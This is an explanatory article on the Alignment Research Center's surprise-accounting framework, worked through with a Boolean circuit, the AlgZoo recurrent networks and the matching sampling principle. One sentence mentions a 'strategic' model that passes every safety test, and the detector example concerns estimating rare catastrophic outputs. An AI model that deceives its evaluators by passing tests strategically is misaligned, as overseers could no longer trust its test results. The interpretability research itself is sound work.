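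Whether a search finds the pattern therefore depends on the size and order of its steps. This matters for ARC's 2024 plan, which was to write a generic explanation with many free parameters, like the "same" or "different" settings for each pair of wires, and adjust them by gradient descent to reduce total surprise. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, changes all the parameters at once, but it too moves only in directions that help immediately. ARC expected to run the search alongside the network's own training, so that the explanation could account for how training had selected the network. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than even odds that gradient descent can find explanations about as easily as it finds the behaviors themselves.

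### Knowing when to stop

To judge whether a better explanation is likely to exist, Hilton compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior. If you examine N random candidates and keep the best, you can expect to find something about as rare as one in N, and your search has applied log₂ N **bits of optimization**. If the best explanation totals 40 bits but the search used only 23, several facts counted as separate coincidences probably have a common cause. If the two numbers are equal, there is no particular reason to expect a better explanation.

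The Alignment Research Center now uses this comparison to define "full understanding" of a network as an estimate of its performance with no more total surprise than the bits of optimization that selected the network. Nobody can count those bits directly for a trained network, but they can't exceed the number of bits needed to store its weights.

The rule seems to work on the circuit. Hilton chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, built the bottom half as its mirror image, and joined them with an OR. A circuit fits this pattern only if 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 features match. If each gate is an AND or an OR with equal probability, and each wire has a NOT half the time, a random circuit fits with probability 2⁻²³, about one in 8.4 million. That is 23 bits of optimization, which equals the total surprise. Hilton concluded that there was no more structure to exploit, unless his construction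 was accidentally redundant or a pattern had appeared by chance.

It was redundant. By De Morgan's law, you can remove a NOT from a gate's output by switching the gate's type and reversing the NOTs on both of its inputs. If you do this from the final gate back, you can turn any circuit of this shape into an equivalent one that has NOTs only on the 16 wires nearest the inputs. The rewriting adds no bits because it works for every such circuit. The Alignment Research Center likewise counts no bits for rewriting its small trained networks in a standard form. Each rewritten circuit corresponds to exactly 2¹⁴ originals, so a random circuit is still random after rewriting.

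In this form, the explanation requires the final gate to be an OR, the seven pairs of gates to be of opposite types, and the eight pairs of input wires to differ in their NOTs. Those 16 facts total 16 bits. Hilton's other 7 bits were for matching NOTs on wires deeper in the circuit. His circuit has those matches, but the two halves could be exact opposites without them. The 23 bits of optimization used for comparison included selection that made no difference to the output, so an explanation that was 7 bits too long still passed.

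Counting only the selection that matters for the output leads to a much lower number. The two halves don't have to be exact opposites. It is enough that the bottom half is TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE. To find out how often this happens, let *q* be the probability that one random tree of gates is TRUE whenever a second random tree of the same shape is TRUE. For single inputs, each with or without a NOT, *q* is ½. Each new layer adds a gate to both trees:

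- If the two gates are the same type, both pairs of branches must have the property, which has probability *q*².
- If the second tree's gate is an AND and the first tree's is an OR, one pair of branches is enough, which has probability 2*q* − *q*².
- If the second tree's gate is an OR and the first tree's is an AND, the property can't hold.

The first case covers half the combinations and the other two cover a quarter each, so the new value of *q* is (*q*² + 2*q*)/4. Three layers take *q* from 0.5 to 0.3125, 0.181 and 0.098. The final gate must also be an OR, which halves the probability. So about 4.9% of all circuits in Hilton's class always output TRUE. Finding one by drawing circuits at random would take around 20 draws, which is only 4.3 bits of optimization.

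Many of those circuits have an explanation that takes fewer bits than the one based on mirror-image halves. Suppose that, after rewriting, every gate between input *x*₁ and the output is an OR in both halves, and that *x*₁ has a NOT in only one half. The circuit then computes "*x*₁ or not *x*₁, or something else", which is always TRUE. This explanation uses eight facts, worth one bit each: the final gate, three gates in each half, and the mismatched NOT. Even 8 bits overstates the coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any of the eight inputs.

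So to apply the stopping rule, we need to identify carefully what the optimization was for. Hilton built his circuit to have mirror-image halves, but training selects a network for its score on some task, and the relevant comparison is with the fraction of networks that would score as well by any means.

### Lookup tables

The same comparison helps with memorized facts. A lookup table lists the answer to every question separately. ARC considers this good enough if no other explanation has lower total surprise, though people often object that such a list doesn't explain anything.

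Suppose a network can name the capitals of 195 countries. If each answer could have been any of 1,000 cities, a table of the answers takes about 10 bits per country, or 1,940 bits in total. No rule gives a country's capital from its name, so any explanation of the answers probably can't use many fewer bits.

Now suppose that the network gives the past tense of 5,000 English verbs, 200 of which are irregular. At 10 bits per verb, a table takes 50,000 bits. Another explanation describes how the network adds "-ed" and then lists the exceptions. Each exception takes about 12 bits to identify the verb and 10 more to give its past tense, so the exceptions take about 4,500 bits in total. This mixed explanation takes fewer bits than the table as long as the "-ed" rule can be explained in fewer than about 45,000 bits. An explanation can therefore list exceptions and still score well, but it scores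 worse if it lists cases that a rule would cover.

For the Boolean circuit, a table of all 256 outputs takes 256 bits and leaves 0 bits of surprise in the outputs. The total is the same as with no explanation, because the table only moves the bits from one side of the sum to the other. We can tell that a better explanation exists before we find any pattern. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires, each with two possible settings, so 45 bits describe it completely and determine all 256 outputs. For the same reason, a network can't hold a memorized table that takes more bits than its weights. If listing a network's behavior case by case takes more bits than that, some of the cases must be connected.

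### Are 256 outputs really 256 surprises?

The starting figure of 256 bits treats the outputs as independent coin flips, but they are not. There are 2²⁵⁶ ways to fill in a table of 256 outputs but only 2⁴⁵ circuits in the class, so almost none of those tables can come from one of these circuits. An observer who knew this and learned from each run would soon expect TRUE. Her surprise at the successive outputs would add up to the surprise of the whole record, 4.3 bits.

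ARC has reason to ignore this kind of learning because, as it explains in a 2026 overview of its research, a mechanistic estimate must never assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. Predicting that the 200th output will be TRUE because the first 199 were relies on that assumption. The 256 bits are the surprise of an observer who reasons only from the circuit's structure and so far knows nothing about that structure.

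A drawback of this choice is that the total depends on how many runs one counts, since each run adds its own surprise. Suppose someone had checked only *m* of the 256 inputs. "The final gate is an OR" would then total 1 + 0.415*m* bits, while the full pattern would still total 23. The full pattern has the lower total only if *m* is at least 54. With 50 tests, the OR explanation would score better, even though it leaves much to luck and the full pattern is the true reason.

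A neural network that takes real numbers as inputs has infinitely many possible inputs, so there is no obvious number of runs to count. Hilton suggests starting with a claim that sampling can support, such as "the model does this less than once in a million runs", finding the best explanation for it, and then using that explanation to estimate the true rate. He thinks the 23-bit explanation would probably also be the best one for the weaker claim that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. Someone who found it while explaining the weaker claim would then learn that the circuit outputs TRUE on all inputs.

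Counting each output separately can also make a selective explanation score better than a fuller one. After rewriting, one half of Hilton's circuit ends in an OR and the other in an AND. An explanation that includes both facts and the final OR takes 3 bits. The two halves are then TRUE with probability 3/4 and 1/4, the output is TRUE with probability 13/16, and the total is 79.7 bits. An explanation that leaves out the AND takes 2 bits. The estimator then treats that half as a coin flip, the output's probability of being TRUE rises to 7/8, and the total falls to 51.3 bits, a 28-bit improvement from omitting a true and relevant fact.

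This is the cherry-picking problem again, and minimizing total surprise encourages it. Adding another bit for the choice of which half to mention would hardly change the result.

In some circuits, an incomplete explanation scores better than the complete one, though one would usually hope for the reverse, as with 16 bits against 51.3. Suppose that all seven gates in the top half are ORs after rewriting. Hilton's procedure produces such a circuit, or one with the halves swapped, about once in 64 tries. The top half is then TRUE on 255 of the 256 inputs, whichever of its input wires have NOTs. An explanation that mentions only the final gate and these seven gates takes 8 bits. On the one remaining input, the output depends on the bottom half, which the explanation treats as a coin flip, adding 1 bit. The total is 9 bits, which is better than the 16 bits for the explanation that covers every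 input.

The 9-bit explanation is a reasonable account of why the output is nearly always TRUE. But the bottom half is the only reason the output is TRUE on the one input this explanation doesn't cover, and it adds just 1 bit to the total. If a second mechanism in a network matters only in rare cases, its effect on the score can be just as small.

### What a fact costs depends on the alternatives

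The OR gate adds 1 bit of surprise because Hilton assumed it was equally likely to have been an AND gate. In doing so, he chose a **reference class**, a set of alternative circuits with a probability for each. A different reference class can change how surprising each fact is.

Suppose each gate could also have been an XOR, which outputs TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE. With three equally likely types, specifying that the final gate is an OR takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Each of the other seven gates in the bottom half must be the one type of the three that mirrors its counterpart, so the eight gates take 8 × log₂ 3 = 12.7 bits. The NOTs add 15 bits, for a total of 27.7.

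If ANDs are instead nine times as common as ORs, an OR has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of surprise. Two gates are of opposite types 18% of the time, so each such pair has 2.5 bits of surprise.

More generally, a two-input gate gives an output for each of four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. If all 16 are equally likely, any NOTs on the incoming wires become part of the gate. Each of the seven bottom gates and the final gate then has to be one particular gate out of 16, which is 4 bits of surprise per gate.

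At the other extreme, the reference class could be the circuits that Hilton's procedure can produce. All of these output TRUE on every input, so there is nothing to explain.

| Reference class | Cost of "the final gate is an OR" | Total surprise with the full pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AND and OR equally likely, NOTs on any wire (Hilton's choice) | 1 | 23 |
| The same circuits, rewritten with NOTs only at the inputs | 1 | 16 |
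| AND, OR and XOR equally likely | 1.6 | 27.7 |
| AND nine times as common as OR | 3.3 | 35.6 |
| All 16 two-input gates equally likely | 4 | 32 |
| Circuits from Hilton's procedure | 0 | 0 |

Each class involves further choices. One could argue that an explanation's total should include the bits needed to specify which of the 15 gates it refers to, which would add log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, for each gate it mentions separately. Hilton's accounting doesn't count these bits.

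Some conclusions survive these changes. In every class except the last, where nothing needs explaining, the full pattern beats the OR gate alone by more than 70 bits. The stopping rule also holds up better than one might expect, because the number of bits of optimization depends on the reference class too. When every two-input gate is equally likely, a random circuit fits the full pattern with probability 2⁻³², so selecting for that pattern takes 32 bits of optimization, the same as the total surprise. Surprise and optimization have to be calculated with the same reference class, since otherwise almost any explanation could be made to look complete.

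However, a difference of a few bits means very little. Whether 16 bits is a better score than 23 depends on whether a NOT deep in the circuit counts as a separate fact or as part of the notation. But a small residual might be the only trace of a second mechanism, so a few bits could determine whether that mechanism is detected.

Hilton concedes that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary, which makes surprise accounting hard to define exactly. He would like to allow explanations that use different reference classes, several at once, or even subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact set of probabilities. As of 2024, he considered the problem unresolved.

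### How it differs from other ways of trading simplicity against fit

Statisticians have long used scores that add a penalty for complexity to a penalty for poor fit. Hilton calls total surprise very similar to one of them, the **Bayesian information criterion** (BIC). For a model with *k* parameters fitted to *n* data points, the BIC is *k* ln *n* − 2 ln L, where L is the highest probability that the model can give the data. Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts this to bits:

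(*k*/2) log₂ *n* + log₂(1/L).

The first part counts ½ log₂ *n* bits for each parameter, whereas surprise accounting counts 1 bit for each yes-or-no fact. The second part is the surprise of the data given the model.

With 256 data points, the BIC adds a penalty of 4 bits per parameter. If we treat the facts about the circuit as parameters, the OR gate totals 110.25 bits, adding the pattern of NOTs raises this to 155.2, and the full pattern totals 92. This ranks the explanations differently from surprise accounting, and adding the pattern of NOTs, which took almost no bits there, now looks like a serious mistake. But the BIC's penalty is meant for parameters that can take any value, such as the slope of a line, because more data makes it worthwhile to state them more precisely. A yes-or-no fact never needs more than 1 bit, so the penalty doesn't carry over to surprise accounting, even though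 the two methods have the same form.

A closer relative is the **minimum description length** principle, under which the best model is the one that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data once the model is known. The obvious data for the circuit are the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. The best model would then be one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, which is far simpler than the circuit. If the model has to consist of gates, "*x*₁ OR NOT *x*₁" is enough.

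That summarizes the data well, but it doesn't describe the circuit that produced them. In surprise accounting, we take the circuit as given and try to explain why it always outputs TRUE. For the thousand safety tests, the minimum description length summary would be "the model always passes", which doesn't distinguish a benign model from a strategic one.

Minimum description length comes much closer to surprise accounting if we take the circuit itself as the data. Describing an arbitrary circuit of this shape takes 45 bits. If the bottom half mirrors the top half, we only need to describe the seven top gates and one wire from each of the 15 pairs, which takes 22 bits. The pattern shortens the description by 23 bits, exactly the surprise of the full explanation. In general, if only one circuit in 2ᵏ has some property, we can number the circuits that have it and identify any one of them with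 *k* fewer bits.

That connection suggests a less arbitrary way to choose a reference class. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A related measure, sophistication, is roughly the length of the shortest program that picks out a set in which the object is a typical member. For Hilton's circuit, the set would be the circuits with mirrored halves. The program would record that structure, and the 22 bits needed to pick out his circuit from the set look random.

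These measures replace the reference class with a programming language. Switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but for a circuit this small the constant could easily be larger than 23 bits. Also, no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. In its 2026 overview, ARC describes this kind of compression, with limits on computing time, as its current best guess about how to communicate a network's structure, but says it doesn't yet have a good way to encode that structure.

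## Applying the score to small trained networks

Hilton built his Boolean circuit around a pattern, so he knew in advance that it had a short explanation. Researchers don't have that assurance with a trained network, because nobody designs its weights. To try its methods on trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trained small networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, each on a simple task, and released them as AlgZoo in January 2026. ARC thinks the field has focused on partly understanding enormous networks and neglected fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models do AlgZoo's tasks easily, so anyone who hopes to explain language models completely should first be able to explain these networks.

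ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.4, 1.7, 0.9, 1.2, the right answer is "fourth".

These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and carry a few activations from each step to the next as a memory. The activations start at zero. At each step, the network computes

new activations = ReLU(*W* × old activations + *w* × new number),

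where *W* is a table of memory weights and *w* is a list of input weights. After the last number, a table of output weights converts the activations into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. A network with *d* neurons and *n* numbers to read has *d* input weights, *d*² memory weights and *n* × *d* output weights. ARC measures accuracy on random lists drawn from the standard normal distribution.

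| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Handmade version | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Not understood |

### Ten weights

With two numbers, *x* and then *y*, the second-largest is the smaller one. The handmade network finds it with two neurons. After the first step, the neurons hold ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). After the second, they hold ReLU(*y* − *x*) and ReLU(*x* − *y*), so one neuron holds the gap between the numbers and the other holds zero. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. If *y* is larger, the first position scores higher, which is correct because *x* is the smaller number.

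ARC worked out this design by analyzing the trained network, which is a distorted copy of it. Rescaling the neurons turns the input weights into 1 and −1 without changing the network's outputs. Suppose *x* is positive. After the second step, the neurons hold

ReLU(*y* − *px*) and ReLU(*rx* − *y*),

where *p* is between 0 and 1 and *r* is at least 1. (In the handmade network both equal 1.) Let *D* be the second position's score minus the first's. *D* equals *v* times the second neuron minus *u* times the first, with *u* and *v* positive. The network is right if *D* is positive when *x* is larger and negative when *y* is larger.

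| Value of *y* | Active neurons | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Above *rx* | First only | *upx* − *uy*, which is negative |
| Between *px* and *rx* | Both | (*up* + *vr*)*x* − (*u* + *v*)*y* |
| Below *px* | Second only | *vrx* − *vy*, which is positive |

The network is right in the top row, where *y* is larger than *x*, and in the bottom row, where *y* is smaller. Mistakes can happen in the middle row, which includes the case where *x* and *y* are equal. *D* changes sign at exactly the right place only if the coefficients *up* + *vr* and *u* + *v* are equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). When *x* is negative, the other two memory weights replace *p* and *r*, which gives three more regions and a second near-equality.

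The error rate follows from these six regions. On a plane with axes *x* and *y*, the network is wrong only in the two slivers between the line *y* = *x* and the lines where *D* is zero. A pair of independent standard normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability of an error is the slivers' share of the full circle. An error of one part in 2,048 in the coefficients tilts each line where *D* is zero away from *y* = *x* by 1/4,096 of a radian. The two slivers together therefore cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, or about 1 part in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Reaching this precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

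### Counting the 40 bits

The Alignment Research Center counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 memory weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 outer regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in each of the 2 middle regions | 22 |
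| **Total** | **40** |

As with the rewritten circuit, rescaling the neurons and deriving the regions add no surprise. The behavior adds about 0 bits because the calculation is essentially exact. The behavior here is a single number, the accuracy, whereas for the Boolean circuit it was 256 separate outputs, so there is no need to choose how many runs to count.

ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that selected the network, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal, but it didn't measure that optimization. The only firm limit on it is the space needed to store the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. The match therefore depends on whether an accurate network must have the features on the list.

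It does for the 22 bits, because any network of this shape has to switch its answer along the line *y* = *x*, both where the numbers are positive and where they are negative, and different memory weights control the switch in each place. An error rate this low therefore requires two close coincidences, however the rest of the network is arranged.

The other 18 bits are too many. In the outer regions only one neuron is active, so the ratio of the two coefficients is just *p* or *r*, or the corresponding weight for negative *x*. The explanation has already established whether each of these is above or below 1, so the 4 bits for the outer regions count the same facts twice. Some of the remaining 14 bits pay for features that the network doesn't need:

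- The output weights matter only through two differences between them, so four signs reduce to two facts.
- The two neurons could trade places, so the input weights only need to have opposite signs. That is 1 bit instead of 2.
- The network would work just as well if *p* were negative, as long as it stayed below 1. If the weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, and above or below 1 in size, this costs 0.4 bits instead of 2. The same goes for one of the weights that matter when *x* is negative.

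With these changes, the 18 bits fall to about 8 and the total to about 30. Every network of this shape with such a low error rate must have these features, so a random network would do as well with probability roughly 2⁻³⁰. The total surprise and the bits of optimization then agree to within a few bits. ARC's claim of full understanding is therefore better supported than its own figure of 40 suggests, though both numbers still depend on treating signs and sizes as coin flips.

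### Thirty-two weights

The next network has four neurons and takes three numbers as input. ARC could have checked it region by region too, but it has enough regions that ARC wouldn't have considered the resulting explanation adequate. Instead, its researchers looked for symmetries that let one check cover several regions. In the handmade two-neuron network, for example, flipping the sign of both inputs has the same effect as swapping the neurons. An explanation that establishes this only needs to cover the regions where *x* is positive. In a trained network such symmetries hold only approximately, so using them saves bits and computation but introduces some error.

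Notes by George Robinson and by Hilton give the full analysis. Hilton's notes estimate the network's accuracy in two ways, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. ARC found it could roughly match the efficiency of random sampling, and it thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than with the ten-weight network. The analysis also led to a handmade version that makes about one mistake in 10,000 lists, compared with one in 67 for the trained network.

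### Why checking every region fails in deeper networks

A recurrent network's depth is its number of steps. The ten-weight network has two regions after its first step, depending on the sign of *x*, and the second step splits each into three. As a new number increases, each neuron can switch on or off once, so with 16 neurons a step can split a region into 17 pieces. After the first step, nine more could turn two regions into 2 × 17⁹, or about 240 billion.

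Even at one bit per region, that explanation would be far too long. The 432 weights of the largest network take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so training can't have applied more optimization than that. If only one in a million of those regions existed, one bit for each would still come to about 240,000 bits. As with an oversized lookup table, many of the regions must behave correctly for shared reasons, and an explanation has to include those reasons.

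### Five neurons out of sixteen

To look for shared reasons in the 432-weight network, which reads ten numbers, ARC tried to work out what individual neurons compute. It found five neurons that depend almost entirely on one another and on the newest number, with memory weights close to 0, 1 or −1:

- **Neurons 2 and 4** add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum as of the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it.
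- **Neuron 7** holds how far the newest number falls short of the maximum.
- **Neuron 6** holds the same shortfall, but for a maximum that leaves out the number just before the newest.
- **Neuron 1** does the same but leaves out the number two places before the newest.

In the list 0.4, 1.7, 0.9, 1.2, the newest number, 1.2, is 0.5 below the maximum, so neuron 7 holds 0.5. Neuron 6 leaves out the 0.9 and also holds 0.5. Neuron 1 leaves out the 1.7, which makes 1.2 the maximum, so it holds 0. The drop from 0.5 to 0 shows that the number neuron 1 leaves out is the largest, and that the largest of the others is 1.2.

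ARC extended this idea by hand-building a network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima, one for each position in the list. It gets 99% of lists right, compared with 95.3% for the trained network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its explanation of the trained network is incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. This is so even though the formulas for the five neurons follow from the weights by a short proof, apart from small approximations, and the handmade network shows that the method solves the task.

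One obstacle is that the five neurons' incoming weights are only 85 of the 432, and most of the other 11 neurons have much denser connections. The handmade network doesn't help explain those 11, because ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to any of the handmade network's 22. The trained network may find the answer in some other way. The approximations are also a problem. Treating a weight of 0.97 as 1 makes little difference to neuron 2, but neuron 1 depends on four other neurons that have errors of their own. ARC found that these errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated, and it has no account of how they combine. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty in their proofs.

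The score measures how much the partial explanation leaves out. Suppose the network gets 953 of 1,000 random lists right. Before any analysis, the estimated accuracy is 10%, since there are ten positions to choose from, and the results carry about 3,170 bits of surprise. An explanation that implied the true accuracy of 95.3% would leave about 270 bits, because it wouldn't identify which lists the network gets wrong. The formulas for the five neurons remove none of the 2,900-bit difference until someone uses them to raise the estimate. Until then, describing the 85 weights only adds bits, so the total is higher than with no explanation.

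Full understanding in ARC's sense can therefore be very different from what people usually mean by understanding. A tedious check of six cases is enough to fully understand the ten-weight network, but the 432-weight network is not fully understood, even though some of its neurons have neat descriptions. A handmade network can be more accurate than the trained one without explaining why the trained one is right 95.3% of the time, so building one is not enough for full understanding.

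### Attempts since the release

ARC's public challenge for the 432-weight network is to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This requires less than full understanding of the network. A single good estimate could be luck, so ARC suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough, and it expects a solution to require combining decoded neurons with the symmetry methods from the 32-weight network, mostly algorithmically.

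At least two outsiders worked on the problem. One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. A simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activations, though closer to 95% for some subsets. The explanation was still incomplete, because the commenter had fitted the formula to recorded activations and had only a partial idea of how the weights produced it. The commenter also hadn't looked at ten of the other neurons or at how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

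Keane studied the whole network and found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy, so the 11 undecoded neurons matter too. As the network reads the list, its activations follow a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists in which it comes after. For each pair of positions, Keane could then replace the steps after the later of the two numbers with a single linear calculation.

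Keane also found that the network gets every list right if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. This made the main mechanism much easier to see, but it also means the network's mistakes come from the other eight numbers. Another commenter asked whether the analysis could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with the linear calculations but no estimate.

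ARC's own progress since then has been on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a form of cumulant propagation that estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights more accurately than sampling. ARC would have to adapt this method to trained networks, where particular higher cumulants can matter much more. *Returning to ARC* still counts automatically finding explanations of trained networks among the group's most ambitious goals, and puts the chance of achieving those goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete at about 10%.

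## Comparing explanations with random sampling

ARC's challenge for the 432-weight network was to estimate its accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This standard comes from a goal ARC adopted in 2025 and described in *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025). Before then, ARC wanted mechanistic estimates but had no particular benchmark for judging whether a method was good enough.

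Surprise accounting is an awkward benchmark for a trained network because it requires choosing a reference class and counting optimization, and nobody can do that count. Comparing an estimate with random sampling requires neither step. You can run the network until you know its true average very precisely, measure the estimate's error, and work out how many random runs would have given an error of the same size.

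The new goal is also closer to a practical use. Suppose a developer has a detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developer wants to train the model until the detector's average is close to zero, so they need to estimate that average. If catastrophes are rare, sampling is too slow to be practical. But suppose the detector returns 1 exactly when three conditions hold, each holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure implies that they are independent. Then the average is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total, while seeing all three hold together once would take about 10¹⁸.

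### The matching sampling principle

If the output of one run has variance V, the average of N runs has an expected squared error of V/N. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, V is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of 0.005. ARC writes N as 1/ε² and calls ε the tolerance, so the expected squared error is ε²V.

The **matching sampling principle** is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can do at least this well for the same compute, provided it has a suitable explanation to work from. Let M be an architecture (a network's layout without its weights) and θ a set of weights. The network takes a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x in a given context. The conjecture is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is an explanation π, no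 longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε above zero:

- G calculates its estimate from θ, π, c and ε in at most a constant multiple of the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take.
- The squared error of the estimate, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output over x.
- G is mechanistic.

The estimator comes first and has to work for every network with the same architecture, so it can't have the answer for a particular network built in. The explanation comes after the weights but before the context, so it can depend on every detail of the network but not on the question asked about it.

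ARC added the context because, without it, the explanation could simply be the network's average output, which the estimator could copy. With a context of 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ separate averages, far too many for an explanation to list. An explanation that helps with a randomly chosen context has to contain something more general about how the network works.

The condition requires accuracy only on average over contexts. ARC can't require it in every context, because a context might be an arbitrary computer program that the network runs, and no explanation written beforehand could cover the structure of every program. A very rare context hardly affects the average, so an estimate could be badly wrong there and still meet the standard at any tolerance a developer could practically reach. ARC's training scheme includes a search for the input distributions on which the detector returns 1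 most often, and that search could cover part of this gap.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

The first two conditions are exact, but the third has no formal definition. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen.

In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the explanation contains only a crude argument that the average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The mechanistic estimate has to be 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed 1s and keeps the default of 0 for every other input. For *n* = 30, that is about one in ten million. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until it has that explanation.

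The ban also applies to parts of a network. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of two neurons whose activations are correlated on 100 samples. A mechanistic estimator can't assume they are correlated in general, even if the samples came from a calculated model of an earlier layer rather than from real runs. Otherwise the estimator could use samples to draw the kind of conclusion about a component that it isn't allowed to draw about the whole model.

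A mechanistic estimator can still choose at random what to compute. Winer illustrates this with a function that equals 1 if a number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd count. To estimate the function's average over the first 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion, a sampler might evaluate a million of them at random and divide the sum by a million, with a typical error of 0.001. A mechanistic estimator could evaluate the same million but would divide the sum by 2³⁰, because it assigns a default value of 0 to the numbers it hasn't evaluated.

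If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is some 30 times closer than the sampling estimate. But nobody has proved that the values are independent. If they were biased to one side for a reason nobody had noticed, the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero, while sampling would reveal the bias. ARC holds that there would then be some argument for the bias, which someone could supply to the estimator. The principle therefore depends on such arguments existing whenever the default fails.

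### Structure, chance and selection

When an estimate is off, the principle requires an explanation of the error. ARC's example is a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Mean propagation estimates an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs can reveal the difference. If the circuit's 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 0.5, so something must have caused the gap of 0.01.

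One possible cause is that different gates share inputs. For example, in (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ AND *x*₃), mean propagation treats the two halves as independent and estimates 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the output is 1 only when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. A good explanation of the larger circuit would list the shared inputs that matter, and the estimator could then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

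The gap could also be due to chance. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, so there are 1,024 different cases, and the output is 1 in 49% of them. That needs no further explanation, because filling in 1,024 cases by coin flips would give an average at least this far from 0.5 more than half the time. The explanation should include the structural fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, which the estimator has to find by computing the cases.

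If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it can compute half of the 1,024 cases and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random runs. This factor of four is the estimator's smallest advantage. With many fewer runs, the default of 0.5 is better than a small sample, and with 1,024 runs the mechanistic estimate is exact. When a network's behavior includes many accidents and there is time to compute a good share of them, knowing the structure helps by only a modest factor. This is why the principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling in the hardest cases will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

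An appendix to the same post describes a gap that comes from selection during training. If training tried a million random circuits, each with ten relevant bits, and kept the one with the lowest average, that average would be about 0.43. A single random circuit would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of an average that low. The circuit's design doesn't account for the low average, but it isn't an accident either, because training selected for it.

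ARC thinks the explanation should include the fact that the circuit was the most extreme of a million. A procedure that followed the training could record this, but it would have no short way to prove it from the circuit alone, so the estimator would have to use it without verification. Checking it would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the size of the network, which ARC considers too slow. In general, an explanation should leave out accidents but include anything that results from how training selected the weights.

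Surprise accounting treats this case the same way. Keeping the best of a million candidates takes about 20 bits of optimization, and an average of 0.43 carries about 20 bits of surprise. Because the two match, there is no reason to look for a deeper explanation. To someone who didn't know the training history, the same 20 bits would look like a sign of undiscovered structure.

### From squared error to bits

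For a yes-or-no behavior, squared error and leftover surprise are nearly the same measurement. Consider 10,000 runs of the circuit that averages 0.49. Given an estimate of 0.5, each output has 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 10,000. Given the correct figure of 0.49, the total averages about 9,997.1 bits. The wrong estimate therefore adds 2.9 bits. In general, if the error is small, the extra surprise over N runs is about

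N × (squared error) / (1.39 × V),

where V is the variance of one run. An estimate that exactly matches N random samples has a squared error of V/N, so it adds about 0.7 bits over N runs, however large N is. To match sampling is to leave a record of N runs less than 1 bit more surprising than it would be to someone who knew the true rate.

The measures differ much more in how they treat the explanation. Surprise accounting counts the coincidences in it, whereas the matching sampling principle only limits its length to about the size of the network. For the 432-weight network, whose weights take up 13,824 bits, an explanation of 40 bits and one of 13,000 bits would both be within this limit. ARC justifies the limit partly by arguing that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its size.

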